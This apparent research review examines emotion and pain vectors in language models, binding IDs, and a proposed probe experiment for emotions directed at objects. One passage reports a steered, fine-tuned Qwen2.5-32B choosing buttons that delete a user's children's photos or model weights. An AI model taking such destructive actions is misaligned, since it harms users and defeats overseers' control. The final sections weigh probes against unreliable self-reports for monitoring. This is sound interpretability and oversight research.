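Steering can thus make a model treat one item in a prompt as better or worse than another. But fear and anger can make a thing equally unattractive while motivating different behaviour. If Maria is afraid of the dog, she will keep away from it, but if she is angry with it, she may march up and shout. A preference score would be low in both cases. Berg and Kaiser put dread and frustration together at the negative end of one vector, and acknowledge that they treat valence as a single thing.

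Their design could be extended to test whether the model attaches particular emotions to the zones, rather than only good or bad. A researcher could steer the visits to one zone with a vector for fear and the visits to the other with a vector for anger, after matching the two for unpleasantness. The model should then show no clear preference when asked where to continue. But if it had attached the particular emotions to the zones, it should name the fear zone when asked where it would want a guard and the anger zone when asked where it would make a complaint. If it gave the same answer to both questions, or answered at random, it would have attached only good or bad to the zones.

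Evidence that a model can use a value placed on an item doesn't show that the model places values on items itself. Sofroniew and colleagues and Gilg and colleagues both applied a vector directly to the words for an activity or task. Berg and Kaiser steered only the descriptions of the visits, so the model had to connect the value to the zone's name itself, but the value still came from the researchers.

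A test without steering could use a story that describes one zone as the scene of several accidents and the other as quiet, then mentions both names in neutral sentences. A researcher would check whether the bad reading returns at the accident zone's name, remove it there and in the keys and values stored with the description, and see whether the model still avoids that zone. It might well do so, since Gemma's choices barely changed when Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction. For example, the model could use the description of the accidents to infer again that the zone is dangerous.

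## Does it matter who the harm is aimed at?

Unlike fear, which may have no object, an insult needs a target, so researchers can test whether a model treats an insult to itself differently from an insult to someone else. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) ran such a test in *The Pain Axis*, using a vector for pain in 25 open-weight models. Berg also co-wrote the study of the two meaningless zones.

Three roles are easy to confuse in tests like this. Suppose the postman insults Tom, who is asleep and never finds out, and Maria overhears and is furious with the postman. Tom is the victim of the harm, Maria is the experiencer because the anger is hers, and the postman is the object of her anger. When a user insults a chatbot, the chatbot tends to fill all three roles, because it is the victim, any hurt would be its own, and the hurt might be about its own failings.

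### Pain compared with what?

Tagliabue and colleagues use "pain" broadly. They wrote 20 sentences for each of five kinds: physical pain, psychological pain such as grief, social pain such as humiliation, moral injury (having to act against one's values) and cognitive pain, such as repeated failure. They wrote as many for each of five controls, which resemble pain in some way without including it:

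- fear, where a threat has not yet done any harm
- other negative emotions, mainly anger and disgust
- bad states of the world, such as decay or taxes
- harmless bodily sensations, such as the weight of a blanket
- neutral statements, such as "The train enters the station."

They added "I feel:" to each sentence, recorded the activation at the colon, and subtracted the average control activation from the average pain activation. They then removed the main directions along which the control activations varied. They made one vector from naturally worded sentences and another from sentences with a fixed template, and averaged the two vectors' scores in their conversation tests. In every model, a naturally worded pain sentence outscored a control sentence at least 93% of the time.

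Another set of sentences described injuries that the injured person could not feel. These sentences scored well below the pain sentences in every model, but above the other controls. The vector therefore responds mainly to felt pain and only partly to injury.

The pain vector depends heavily on which control sentences we subtract, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, where the first measures general unpleasantness and the second measures whatever is specific to pain. The averages are (4, 3) for pain, (4, 0) for fear and (0, 0) for neutral sentences. If we subtract the neutral average from the other two, the pain vector is (4, 3), the fear vector is (4, 0), and their cosine similarity is 0.8. If we instead subtract an even mix of fearful and neutral sentences from pain, the pain vector becomes (2, 3) and its similarity to the same fear vector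 falls to 0.55. If we subtract only the fearful sentences, the pain vector becomes (0, 3) and the similarity is zero.

The real vectors show the same effect:

| Vectors compared | Similarity with the original recipe | Similarity with a neutral baseline for all |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Pain and negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Fear and negative emotion | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Tagliabue and colleagues' original pain vector measures how painful a text is compared with other unpleasant texts, so it leaves out much of the general negative tone. Measured this way, pain appears to have little in common with fear. When the baseline is neutral text instead, pain is closer to negative emotion than fear is, and Tagliabue and colleagues accept that pain shares a substantial component with both. Leaving out the general tone helps when testing whether it matters who the harm is aimed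 at, but it also means that a very distressing conversation can get a low pain score.

### An insulted model and a grieving user

Tagliabue and colleagues then wrote 420 short conversations in 21 categories. In 11 of them, the user mistreats the model, for example by gaslighting it, repeatedly rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In five, the user is suffering, and the other five are neutral. The researchers measured the scores at the last token before the reply and expressed them in standard deviations from each model's average across all the conversations.

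| Vector | Harm aimed at the model | User's suffering | Neutral conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

The pain score was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering in all 25 models. The other three vectors showed the opposite order, though the difference for negative emotion was very small. A single general tone can't explain why the pain score was higher for one kind of conversation and the fear score was higher for the other.

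The drop for suffering users comes almost entirely from one category. Conversations about the user's physical pain, such as a migraine or a kidney stone, averaged −1.43, lower than casual chat. The other four categories of suffering averaged about −0.39, practically the same as the neutral conversations. So harm to the model raises the score, but there is little evidence that a user's suffering generally lowers it.

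The two sets of conversations also differ in the kind of harm. In one, the model faces hostility and pressure, while in the other, the user faces grief, abuse, a crisis or illness. The vector could be responding to the kind of harm, regardless of who suffers it.

Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the gap between the scores for harm to the model and the user's suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the procedure with averages of ordinary word vectors, which Barenholtz had found could recognise emotions in stories fairly well. The gap was 1.03 in the language models, but ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 across four sets of word vectors. Rewriting the pain sentences in the third person lowered their average score in the language models from 0.84 to −0.07, but with three of the four sets of word vectors, the score rose or hardly changed. However, the user's physical pain scored lowest or second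 lowest with three of the sets, so its very low score may be partly due to its vocabulary.

Another possible explanation is that hostile users address the model as "you", while suffering users talk about themselves. To test this, the researchers wrote 60 messages that praised, comforted or affirmed the listener. These averaged −0.03, well below the hostile messages but above the neutral average of −0.35. The kind messages thus exceeded the neutral average by about two-fifths as much as the hostile ones did. Talking about the model may raise the score a little, although two neutral categories, creative requests and philosophical musings, scored nearly as high as the kind messages.

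### Turning the insults round

A fairer comparison changes only the target of the hostile words. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 hostile conversations so that users said the same things about themselves. For example, "You're an idiot. A very polished idiot." became "I'm an idiot. A very polished idiot."

| What the user says | Pain score when aimed at the model | Pain score when aimed at the user | Models with a lower score |
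|---|---|---|---|
| Angry insults | +0.58 | +0.12 | 22 of 25 |
| Denials of personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 | 22 of 25 |
| Harsh criticism | +0.25 | −0.15 | 24 of 25 |

Changing the target lowered the pain score by 0.45 across all 60 pairs, which is about half of its rise above neutral conversations, which scored −0.36 in this test. The fear score fell by only about 0.2, and the sadness score rose. In 19 of the pairs the rewriting changed more than the target, but the pain score still fell by 0.39 in the other 41.

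The vector evidently responds to more than the words. But changing the target also turns an attack into self-criticism. The user is no longer hostile to anyone else and may seem to need comfort, so the model has to prepare a different reply. Half of the rise remained, so harsh wording raises the pain score even when nobody attacks the model.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tried a different swap on three of the models, presenting the same 20 insults and threats as something the user was saying to the assistant, was going to say to a coworker the next day, or had heard from a partner that morning. Each score below is the rise over neutral requests in the same framing, in standard deviations of the neutral requests' scores. All scores come from the late layer where the researchers had extracted the pain vector.

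| Model | Aimed at the assistant | Aimed at the coworker | Aimed at the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 24.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Harm to the assistant raised the score in every model, but harm to other people raised it more. Tagliabue told Ferrara that the original comparison came from middle layers, so Ferrara rebuilt the vector at every layer. At the middle layers Tagliabue named, harm to the assistant scored clearly highest in Qwen2.5-7B and tied with harm to the coworker in the other two models. Harm to the assistant was reliably highest in only 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 15 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Harm to other people scored highest in most of the later layers.

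Ferrara's framings differ in timing as well as target. The assistant hears the insult now, the user heard it hours ago, and the coworker hasn't heard it yet. Ferrara also used only one framing for each target. Even so, the pain score rises sharply when the user is suffering because their partner insulted them. This suggests that much of the gap in the original conversations came from comparing insults with grief and kidney stones. The pain score is higher for harm to the model at some depths, but not in general.

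### Whoever speaks next

Tagliabue and colleagues warn that their test can't separate the model's own pain from the pain of whoever speaks next. They measured the score just before the model replied, so the victim was also the next speaker.

The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the assistant said every line the user had said, and measured the score where the user was about to reply. Harm to the next speaker still averaged +0.46, and the other speaker's suffering averaged −0.52. The vector therefore isn't tied to the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that Claude uses the same present-speaker vectors for both parties.

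The speaker's identity also made little difference. Harm to the next speaker averaged between +0.57 and +0.60 with neutral speaker labels and with each of nine identities, including Marie Curie, a talking teapot and a masochist. A masochist might mind mistreatment less, so the vector may respond to being a victim rather than to what the victim feels. But assistant models stayed in the masochist's role in only 57% of the replies that revealed an identity. The researchers draw no conclusion from these tests about whose pain the vector represents.

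The last test presented each conversation as a line that one character says to another in a book the user is writing, so the model was neither the target nor the next speaker in the scene. Before standardisation, the gap between harm and suffering shrank to 22% of its usual size, while other differences between conversations shrank only by about half. This result fits both a vector that depends on the next speaker and one that depends on the victim. A conversation in which Tom insults Maria and the postman speaks next could distinguish the two. A high score just before the postman's reply would be hard to explain as his pain, since Maria was the one insulted.

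Williams asks whether an emotion vector reflects a state the model is in or the model's attribution of that state to itself. This question would remain open even for a vector that responded only to harm to the model. Someone may conclude that they are in a bad mood because their girlfriend says so, but that conclusion is a judgement about themselves, not the mood. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that their vector could similarly be a concept that the model uses only for its own pain.

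None of these comparisons changes the object of the hurt by itself:

| Comparison | Victim | Experiencer | Object of the hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful or numb injury | Same | Present or absent | Present or absent |
| Harm to the model or a suffering user | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Insults turned from the model to the user | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Assistant and user swap roles | Changes | Changes | Changes |
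| Ferrara's three framings | Changes | Changes | Same words about a different target |

The experiencer in the table is whoever would feel hurt, since most of the conversations don't describe anyone's feelings. Researchers could change only the object by having a user insult the model over a poem in one conversation and over a calculation in another. The pain score would probably stay much the same, because averaging over many kinds of pain removes information about particular objects from the vector.

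### In pain or worthless?

The vector could still contain one recurring object, the speaker. When Tagliabue and colleagues added it to neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, all 25 models became distressed. As the dose rose, the models moved from vague discomfort to calling themselves failures, worthless or unloved. They rarely mentioned their bodies. The vector also makes words such as "shame", "worthless" and "rejected" more likely.

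Calling oneself worthless is an evaluation of oneself, so the vector may represent an appraisal of the speaker as worthless as much as a state of pain. This would help explain why gaslighting, rejection and denials of personhood gave the highest pain scores. It would also explain part of the effect of reversing the insults, since changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" shifts the insult from the listener to the speaker. The tests can't distinguish the two readings, because whoever would be in pain is also the one whose worth is in question.

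Steering also changed what models did, but the effect was not limited to one victim. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B to stop denying that it has feelings, then gave it a choice between a destructive button and one that did nothing. With the pain vector added, it chose to delete photos of the user's children 75% of the time, its own weights 75% of the time and another model's weights 58% of the time. Without steering, the rates were 0%, 5% and 0%.

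This doesn't look like hostility to the user or self-protection. Asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. Steering also reduced how often it pressed a harmless button described as relieving its pain, from 86% to 56%. Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials following 140 conversations in which a user mistreated it.

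The order of the buttons matters too. Ferrara repeated a version of the task in which the harmful button also came with a promise of relief. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the user's files in 67.3% of trials when that button came first and in 9.4% when it came second. So the steering may partly disrupt how the model compares options, and that disruption would be little evidence about whether the vector is a state or an appraisal.

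### Can models report the pain?

If the vector put a model into a state of pain, the model might be able to report it. Ferrara added the vector while the models answered neutral questions, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a change without emotion, and no change. Because a model could have inferred pain from its own gloomy words, Ferrara included a control condition that showed it the same altered answer without the vector.

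The models almost never named the pain. Ferrara tested the two smaller models, one of them both with and without the original study's fine-tuning, at four doses and with three wordings of the question. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the model never named pain in 120 trials. In the other, Llama named it four times, compared with three times from the altered text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials with and without fine-tuning.

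The information was still present where the models were about to answer, since a linear probe there distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. After some training, the models named the added emotion correctly in every trial on new tasks. This shows that they can learn to use the information, but not that they already had an unused ability to report it. The failure to report pain is equally compatible with a state the model can't describe and with a representation that was never of the model's own pain.

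Ferrara also kept the vector active while the model answered the question. At about the dose used in the original study, no version of any model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. At two and a half times that dose, Llama named it in 37.8%. But when the same steered model judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, it named pain in 38.3%. Qwen2.5-7B called itself worthless when asked how it felt, and wrote much the same way when asked about a passage about a kitchen table.

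At that dose, the pain vector works more like a general tone in whatever the model writes. Sadness and fear sometimes behaved differently. For example, Qwen2.5-32B named fear in 15.8% of its reports about itself and in none of its judgements of the passage. The pain vector showed no such difference, but that doesn't cancel the evidence from the insults. There, the model had to work out from the text who was attacking whom, whereas here the researcher added the same vector at every token, including those of someone else's passage.

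## How could a probe take account of what an emotion is about?

Each probe described so far tests for one property, such as fear, blame or the value of a task. A probe for "Maria is afraid of the dog" would have to identify a person, an emotion and an object, and how they are related. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, with people and countries instead of people and fears, and emotion researchers could use their methods.

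### How models keep track of what goes with what

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. A model that represented the two people and two countries, but not which person went with which country, would have to guess. Feng and Steinhardt found that large enough models in the LLaMA and Pythia families attach matching tags, called binding IDs, to the members of each pair, with one set for Alice and France and another for Bob and Thailand. The model answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

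The tags are vectors, and the model adds them to whatever else it represents about the person or country:

$$h(\text{Alice}) = f(\text{Alice}) + t_1, \qquad h(\text{France}) = f(\text{France}) + u_1$$

Bob and Thailand have the tags $t_2$ and $u_2$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference $u_2 - u_1$ by averaging over 500 samples, then added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand" to exchange the countries' tags. If the model uses the tags to pair people with countries, it should now place Alice in Bangkok. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on the original question fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the people's tags instead had the same effect, and exchanging both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task that a model solves without such tags.

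Under this scheme, "France" can be linked to Alice only by comparing the tag there with the tag at her name. If models treat fears the same way, a linear probe at "dog" might detect that the dog belongs to the first pair but find no trace of Maria or of fear. Averaging over tokens would lose the pairing, as it did with the dog and the exam, so the probe would have to compare two tokens.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a probe that does this. Simple linear probes first detect names, countries, foods and occupations at each token. For every country, food or occupation, the method then picks the name with the best-matching tag and outputs a statement such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The match between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

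$$d(i,j) = (U^\top h_i)^\top S^2\,(U^\top h_j)$$

where $U$ holds 50 directions, out of 5,120, that carry most of the information about pairing, and $S$ gives more weight to the directions with more influence on it.

They built the probes from passages in a fixed template and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes recovered all six facts about two people in 97% of template passages, 55% of stories and 26% of translations. Even in Spanish, they recovered most individual facts. The method never recovered all six when random directions replaced $U$. When a passage described three people, the method was too noisy to separate the second from the third.

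In those passages, a country is always where someone lives, so the word itself determines the relation. An emotion's object is more ambiguous, since "dog" could be what Maria fears or what she is angry with. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies texts with this kind of ambiguity, in which a city might be where someone was born or where they live now. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activation at each city contained two coordinates, one for the person and one for the relation. Moving the activation to different coordinates changed the model's answers in the expected direction.

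In a story, "dog" might similarly go in the square for the first person and the first emotion. The coordinates follow the order in which the text introduces people and relations, so a probe would still have to identify the first emotion as fear. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) had already reported a subspace that encodes order of mention and affects binding.

Order is also less reliable in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models up to 20 clauses such as "Ann loves pie". For clauses in the middle of the list, position alone explained only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B. Models also found the answer through the word in the question, or through a direct pointer to the answer. A probe that relied on order could therefore work perfectly on a short text about two animals but fail on a text as long as a novel.

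### Labelling the roles in a text

Text analysis has methods for identifying what a feeling is about. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a program labels the sentiment towards each named feature of a product or place. For "The soup was wonderful but the waiter was rude", it should return "positive" for the food and "negative" for the service, whereas a single label for the whole sentence would lose the difference.

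Emotion role labelling marks the words that name an emotion's experiencer, cause and target. In "After the film, Maria was terrified of the neighbour's poodle", Maria is the experiencer of fear, the film is its cause and the poodle is its target. The narrower task of emotion-cause extraction is to find only the part of the text that explains the emotion.

These labels identify what an emotion is about, which the usual method for finding emotion vectors leaves out. But an aspect label usually records only good or bad, so it can't separate fear of the waiter from anger at him. Some targets are also never named, as when a review says "overpriced" without mentioning the price. Above all, a label describes the text, so a program that correctly marks "poodle" doesn't show what another model computes when it processes that word. Labelled reviews and news stories would be most useful for testing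 a probe that researchers had first trained on controlled passages.

### A proposed design

The experiment proposed here would use four people (Maria, Tom, Ana and Ben), four animals (a dog, a goat, a goose and a horse) and two similarly unpleasant emotions, fear and anger.

1. **Cross the people, emotions and animals.** Each passage describes one person who is afraid of one animal and angry with another. There are 12 ways to choose the two animals, so four people give 48 combinations. With either emotion first and ten different wordings, that makes 960 passages.
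2. **Hold out some pairings.** The probe never trains on a passage that pairs the dog with the goat or the goose with the horse. That leaves 640 passages for training and 320 for testing.
3. **Add a second person with the opposite emotions.** For example, Maria is afraid of the dog and angry with the goat, while Tom is afraid of the goat and angry with the dog.
4. **Add passages with no object.** Maria has been afraid for weeks and Tom has been angry for weeks, neither about anything in particular. The animals are in the yard.
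5. **Read the activation in two places.** One is the animal's first mention. The other is a later neutral sentence, such as "Maria walked past the dog", which is identical in every version.
6. **Train two kinds of probe.** A linear probe decides between fear and anger from the activation at the animal alone. A second probe compares the animal's tag with the tags at the two emotion phrases.
7. **Compare with simpler methods.** These are an average of ordinary word vectors, a probe with shuffled labels, and a text encoder like the one Gilg and colleagues used as a baseline.

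Step 2 holds out pairs of animals so that, in training, each animal still appears with fear as often as with anger. If we held out "afraid of the dog" itself, the dog would appear only with anger in training, and the probe could learn to associate dogs with anger.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, show that a test without held-out words can be misleading. They trained probes to tell who did what to whom in sentences where, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. At the end of the sentence, the probes were right 98% to 99% of the time for pairs of words they had trained on, but only 28% of the time for a new pair, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this reversal to the probing setup, because it appeared in every part of the activation they tried. At the word for the person, accuracy on new pairs was 59% to 64%, modestly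 above chance. A 2026 test of binding IDs in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* has a similar safeguard, estimating the tags on half the entities and trying them on the other half. The animal passages need a further test with new people and animals.

The first mention is mainly a check for mistakes. Some passages should start with the animal, as in "The dog frightens Maria", so that the model processes "dog" before it reaches any emotion. A probe that scores above 50% there is using an accidental clue in the dataset.

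Probing a later mention of an object is more informative, but the result is harder to interpret. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B text describing a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting, then mentioned the cup again. Probes there identified the two colours 96% and 94% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But when the text also described a bowl, probes at "cup" identified the bowl's colours almost as well as the cup's. The difference was only seven percentage points, and it disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. Researchers should therefore always compare the score at "dog" with the score at "goat", and vary the distance from the original statement.

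### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose Maria is afraid of the dog and angry with the goat. In the swapped version, she is afraid of the goat and angry with the dog. Both versions contain the same words and the same two emotions, so a probe that uses only the average of the word vectors can't distinguish them with better than 50% accuracy.

The model might represent only a general tone, or only that Maria is afraid and angry. It might attach fear to the dog without recording whose fear it is. Or it might represent the dog as frightening to Maria in particular. For each possibility, the table shows how often a perfect probe would choose correctly between fear and anger if the model represented nothing more, and whether the probe's choices would change if researchers swapped the pairing inside the model.

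| Test | Tone only | Maria's state | Value of the animal | Maria's view of the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person and two animals, read at the later "dog" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Two people with opposite emotions, read at "dog" in "Maria walked past the dog" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| No object, read at a later "Maria" or "Tom" | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50%, or 100% with a placeholder object |
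| Swapping the pairing | Nobody's | Nobody's | Maria's and Tom's | Maria's |

The two-person passages are the hardest test. Both people are afraid and angry, and both animals are feared and resented, so only a representation that combines the person, the emotion and the animal can give the right answer. The test without an object needs a separate probe at people's names, with some names held out.

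A real model could represent several of these at once, and its scores would probably fall between the figures in the table. If it used only tags, the linear probe would stay at 50% even where the last column predicts 100%, but the probe that compares tokens would succeed, so the design includes both.

The text encoder's results need more careful interpretation here than in the experiments on preferences, because the passage states who fears what, and a good encoder might well recover that pairing. If the encoder did as well as the model's activations, the probe would have shown only that the pairing is easy to recover from the text. A stricter comparison would use passages that show the emotion without naming it, for instance by describing Maria's trembling hands as the dog comes near.

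### Swapping the pairing

A probe could succeed at reading a pairing that the model never uses. The last step is therefore to exchange the pairing inside the model and see whether behaviour follows. Let $\delta$ be the average activation at feared animals minus the average at resented ones. For the passage in which Maria fears the dog and is angry with the goat, researchers would make two changes:

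$$h(\text{dog}) \leftarrow h(\text{dog}) - \delta, \qquad h(\text{goat}) \leftarrow h(\text{goat}) + \delta$$

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the first is 1 for feared and −1 for resented, and the second is 1 for the dog and −1 for the goat. The dog starts at (1, 1) and the goat at (−1, −1), and $\delta$ is (2, 0). Subtracting $\delta$ from the dog's activation moves it to (−1, 1), and adding $\delta$ to the goat's moves it to (1, −1). The second number is unchanged for each animal, but the dog is now resented and the goat is feared.

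The researchers would then ask the model which gate Maria uses if the dog is lying by one and the goat by the other, and which animal she blames when something has knocked over the bins. Before the swap, she should avoid the dog's gate and blame the goat, and the swap should reverse both answers. If the model had attached only "bad" to both animals, the swap should change neither, because fear and anger were chosen to be about equally unpleasant. Earlier steering experiments added an emotion to a whole passage or made one item better or worse, so they couldn't test whether the model ties a particular emotion to a particular object.

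Tom's choice of gate is also informative if he has never met either animal. His choice should change only if the model attaches the fear to the dog without recording that the fear is Maria's. A sensible reader might take her fear as a warning, though, so the passage should include a line saying that everyone else finds both animals gentle.

The experiment needs several controls. A random vector with the same length as $\delta$ should not swap the answers. The model should still correctly identify which animal has horns, since strong steering can erase information about what each animal is. The researchers should also edit the token after each animal's name, because Feng and Steinhardt found that it can carry binding information.

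We also don't know whether a simple average will work. It worked for Feng and Steinhardt's tags, but when Steele and colleagues used a difference in means to exchange the cup's two colours, the model switched 58% of the time, no more than with a random direction. A single direction trained for the purpose reached 88%, and four reached 100%. A failed swap with $\delta$ would therefore be a reason to try a trained subspace before concluding that the model doesn't use the pairing.

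Researchers should also ask the model "What is Maria afraid of?" and record the answer separately from its choice of gate. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Changing one subspace always altered the colour the model reported but never the person it chose, while changing a different subspace always altered the choice. The two were less cleanly separated in Falcon3-3B. Similarly, a swap could make the model report that Maria fears the goat while it still sends her through the goat's gate.

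### What would count as success

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare takes four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding whether something inside a language model represents a belief, and applies them to emotion. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against pursuing any one condition alone. For example, a probe trained only for accuracy may detect something that merely coincides with truth in a clean dataset. On the animal passages, a probe could similarly detect only order of mention.

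| Condition | Zare's verdict on emotion representations | What the object-conditioned probe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the readings are reliably correct | No direct equivalent | The right emotion for new pairings, people and animals |
| Coherence: the readings are consistent with one another | Partly supported | The same answer for "Maria is afraid of the dog" and "The dog frightens Maria" |
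| Uniformity: one method works across subjects | Not established | One probe for fear of animals, exams and landlords |
| Use: the representation affects behaviour in its characteristic way | Strongest evidence, but only for a weak form | Avoidance that follows fear, and blame that follows anger |

Zare argues that accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, because there is no fact that makes an emotion correct, as there is for a belief. The closest equivalent is appropriateness, which is normative. But a probe for what a story attributes to Maria can be checked against a fact, since the story either presents her as afraid of the dog or doesn't. Including the object therefore restores the accuracy condition for attributed emotions. Zare's point still applies to any emotions of the model's own.

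Existing steering experiments also fall short of the third column's requirement for "use". Zare accepts that emotion vectors change behaviour, but wants evidence that they function as emotions do, for example by directing attention and preparing for action. Steering avoidance and blame separately, each toward the right animal, would provide a small part of that evidence. Coherence is harder to define because emotions don't follow rules like those of logic. Maria can love the goat and be angry with it. A probe for her fear should at least give the same reading when the text is reworded, and a lower one when the text adds that she has stopped being afraid.

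### Whose view of the dog?

A probe could pass all of these tests by detecting how the story describes Maria. That is the right target for the passages above, because the fear is hers. Researchers would be mistaken only if they presented the score as the model's own evaluation of the dog.

Researchers could test whether a probe's score follows Maria's view or the model's own assessment with a story in which she misjudges the danger. Suppose she is terrified of a dog that has never hurt anyone and fond of a goat that has put two walkers in hospital. The researchers would ask the model which animal a visitor should avoid. The score should be high at the word "dog" if it follows Maria's view, and at "goat" if it reflects the model's own assessment.

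A character's appraisal and the narrator's might be hard to separate at a single token. In related work that Steele and colleagues summarise, largely the same part of an activation stored a value whether it was what a character believed or what was true. A different part selected which of the two the model would use. The activation at "dog" might therefore represent "dangerous" in much the same way whether that is Maria's opinion or the narrator's, and to tell them apart a probe would also have to read the part that selects between them.

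Even a high score at "goat" might reflect only a good summary of the facts. Zare notes that human writing already contains the relations between emotion concepts, so a model could learn them without having emotions of its own. Evidence that it has its own emotions would have to track the system's own history. Researchers could get closer by having one user insult the assistant and another ask it to help cheat a pensioner, before both send the same neutral message in the same conversation. They would then swap the users' names and check whether the fear and anger scores change. The assistant would be the experiencer throughout, unlike in the tests that aimed insults at the user. A positive result would still not show whether the evaluation belonged to anything more than the character the model was playing.

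### More objects than anyone can list

People can fear or resent almost anything, so nobody could train a separate probe for each object. The design doesn't require this because both probes take the object from the text. The linear probe identifies which emotion goes with the word at hand, and the other probe finds the phrase with a matching tag.

There is some evidence that this could work for objects outside the training set. In passages with three person-country pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags that linked people to countries with tags from other tasks. The model was right 71% of the time with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with tags from the original task and 33% for guessing. Tags from short biographies transferred less well, with 47% accuracy.

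Objects that have no word of their own are a more serious problem. If Maria is afraid of falling, or is afraid that Tom will leave, a clause describes the object. A researcher could read the activation at the end of the clause, where the model has processed all of it, but would have to test separately whether this works. If Maria is afraid of an unnamed thing in the yard, there may be nothing to read until the text identifies it.

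### Pairings that exist only when the model needs them

The model might look up the fear associated with the dog through attention only when needed, as Sofroniew and colleagues suggest for characters' emotions. In that case, it would not attach fear to "dog" when it mentions the dog again.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence for such a strategy in a different task. They described objects in seven boxes, moved some of the objects, and asked what was in one box. At the last token of the question, probes on CodeLlama 13B were nearly 90% accurate about whether a mentioned object was in that box, but less than 30% accurate about which box each object was in. The model seemed to gather the information relevant to the question instead of keeping track of where every object was.

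A low score at a later neutral "dog" would therefore not show that the model lacks the pairing. Researchers could add a question such as "Which gate does Maria use?" and read the activation just before the answer. If the pairing appears only there, they would know that the model retrieves it on demand. They could also probe attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies low-dimensional parts of attention queries and keys that carry binding information. Its method separates a part for order, usually with two or three dimensions, from a part for particular words, usually with nine or ten. The swap would then have to change both the keys and the activations at "dog" and "goat".

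Retrieval on demand can also fail in ways that matter for emotions. Tang and colleagues found that when a text removes an object from a box, the model marks the object as something not to mention, whichever box the question is about. If a model handled fear the same way, and a passage said that Maria was no longer afraid of the dog but Tom still was, the model might fail to name the dog when asked what Tom fears. Researchers could test this with the two-person passages by having one person get over a fear that the other still has.

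### Does a monitor need the object?

Developers could reasonably doubt that they need probes that track what an emotion is about. Vectors that don't represent an emotion's object already predict and change behaviour, and a jump in the "desperate" vector's activation may be enough to justify a closer look. An operator who wants to know what the desperation is about can read the transcript or ask another model to read it.

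For many purposes, asking the model would be enough, and probably better than using a probe. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt compared their probes with asking the model about each person. On the short stories, asking recovered all the facts 93% of the time, against 55% for the probes. But when the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the stories, asking succeeded only 4% of the time, while the probes stayed at 55%. Probes therefore have the greatest advantage when the operator can't rely on the model's answers. Having a second model read the transcript would avoid that problem, but it can find only what the transcript reveals, and an assistant can be equally polite to everyone even if its appraisals of them differ.

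What an alarm means also depends on what the emotion is about. According to Zare, the thing appraised in anger is a slight to oneself, while in indignation it is the violation of a norm. A single "angry" score can't separate the two.

Adding more concepts to the alarm wouldn't necessarily help. Dawlah and colleagues tested a recent tool that picks out the part of an activation it can most easily translate into words. A probe using the whole activation could identify who did what to whom almost perfectly for familiar pairs. A probe using only the translatable part was right just 57% to 59% of the time, slightly worse than one using a random part of the same size. A monitor based on such a tool might list "model", "user" and "deceive" without showing whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

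To save compute, a developer could run the general emotion vectors all the time and use an object-conditioned probe only on the passages they flag. But this would miss anger at a particular person whenever the general "angry" score stayed low.
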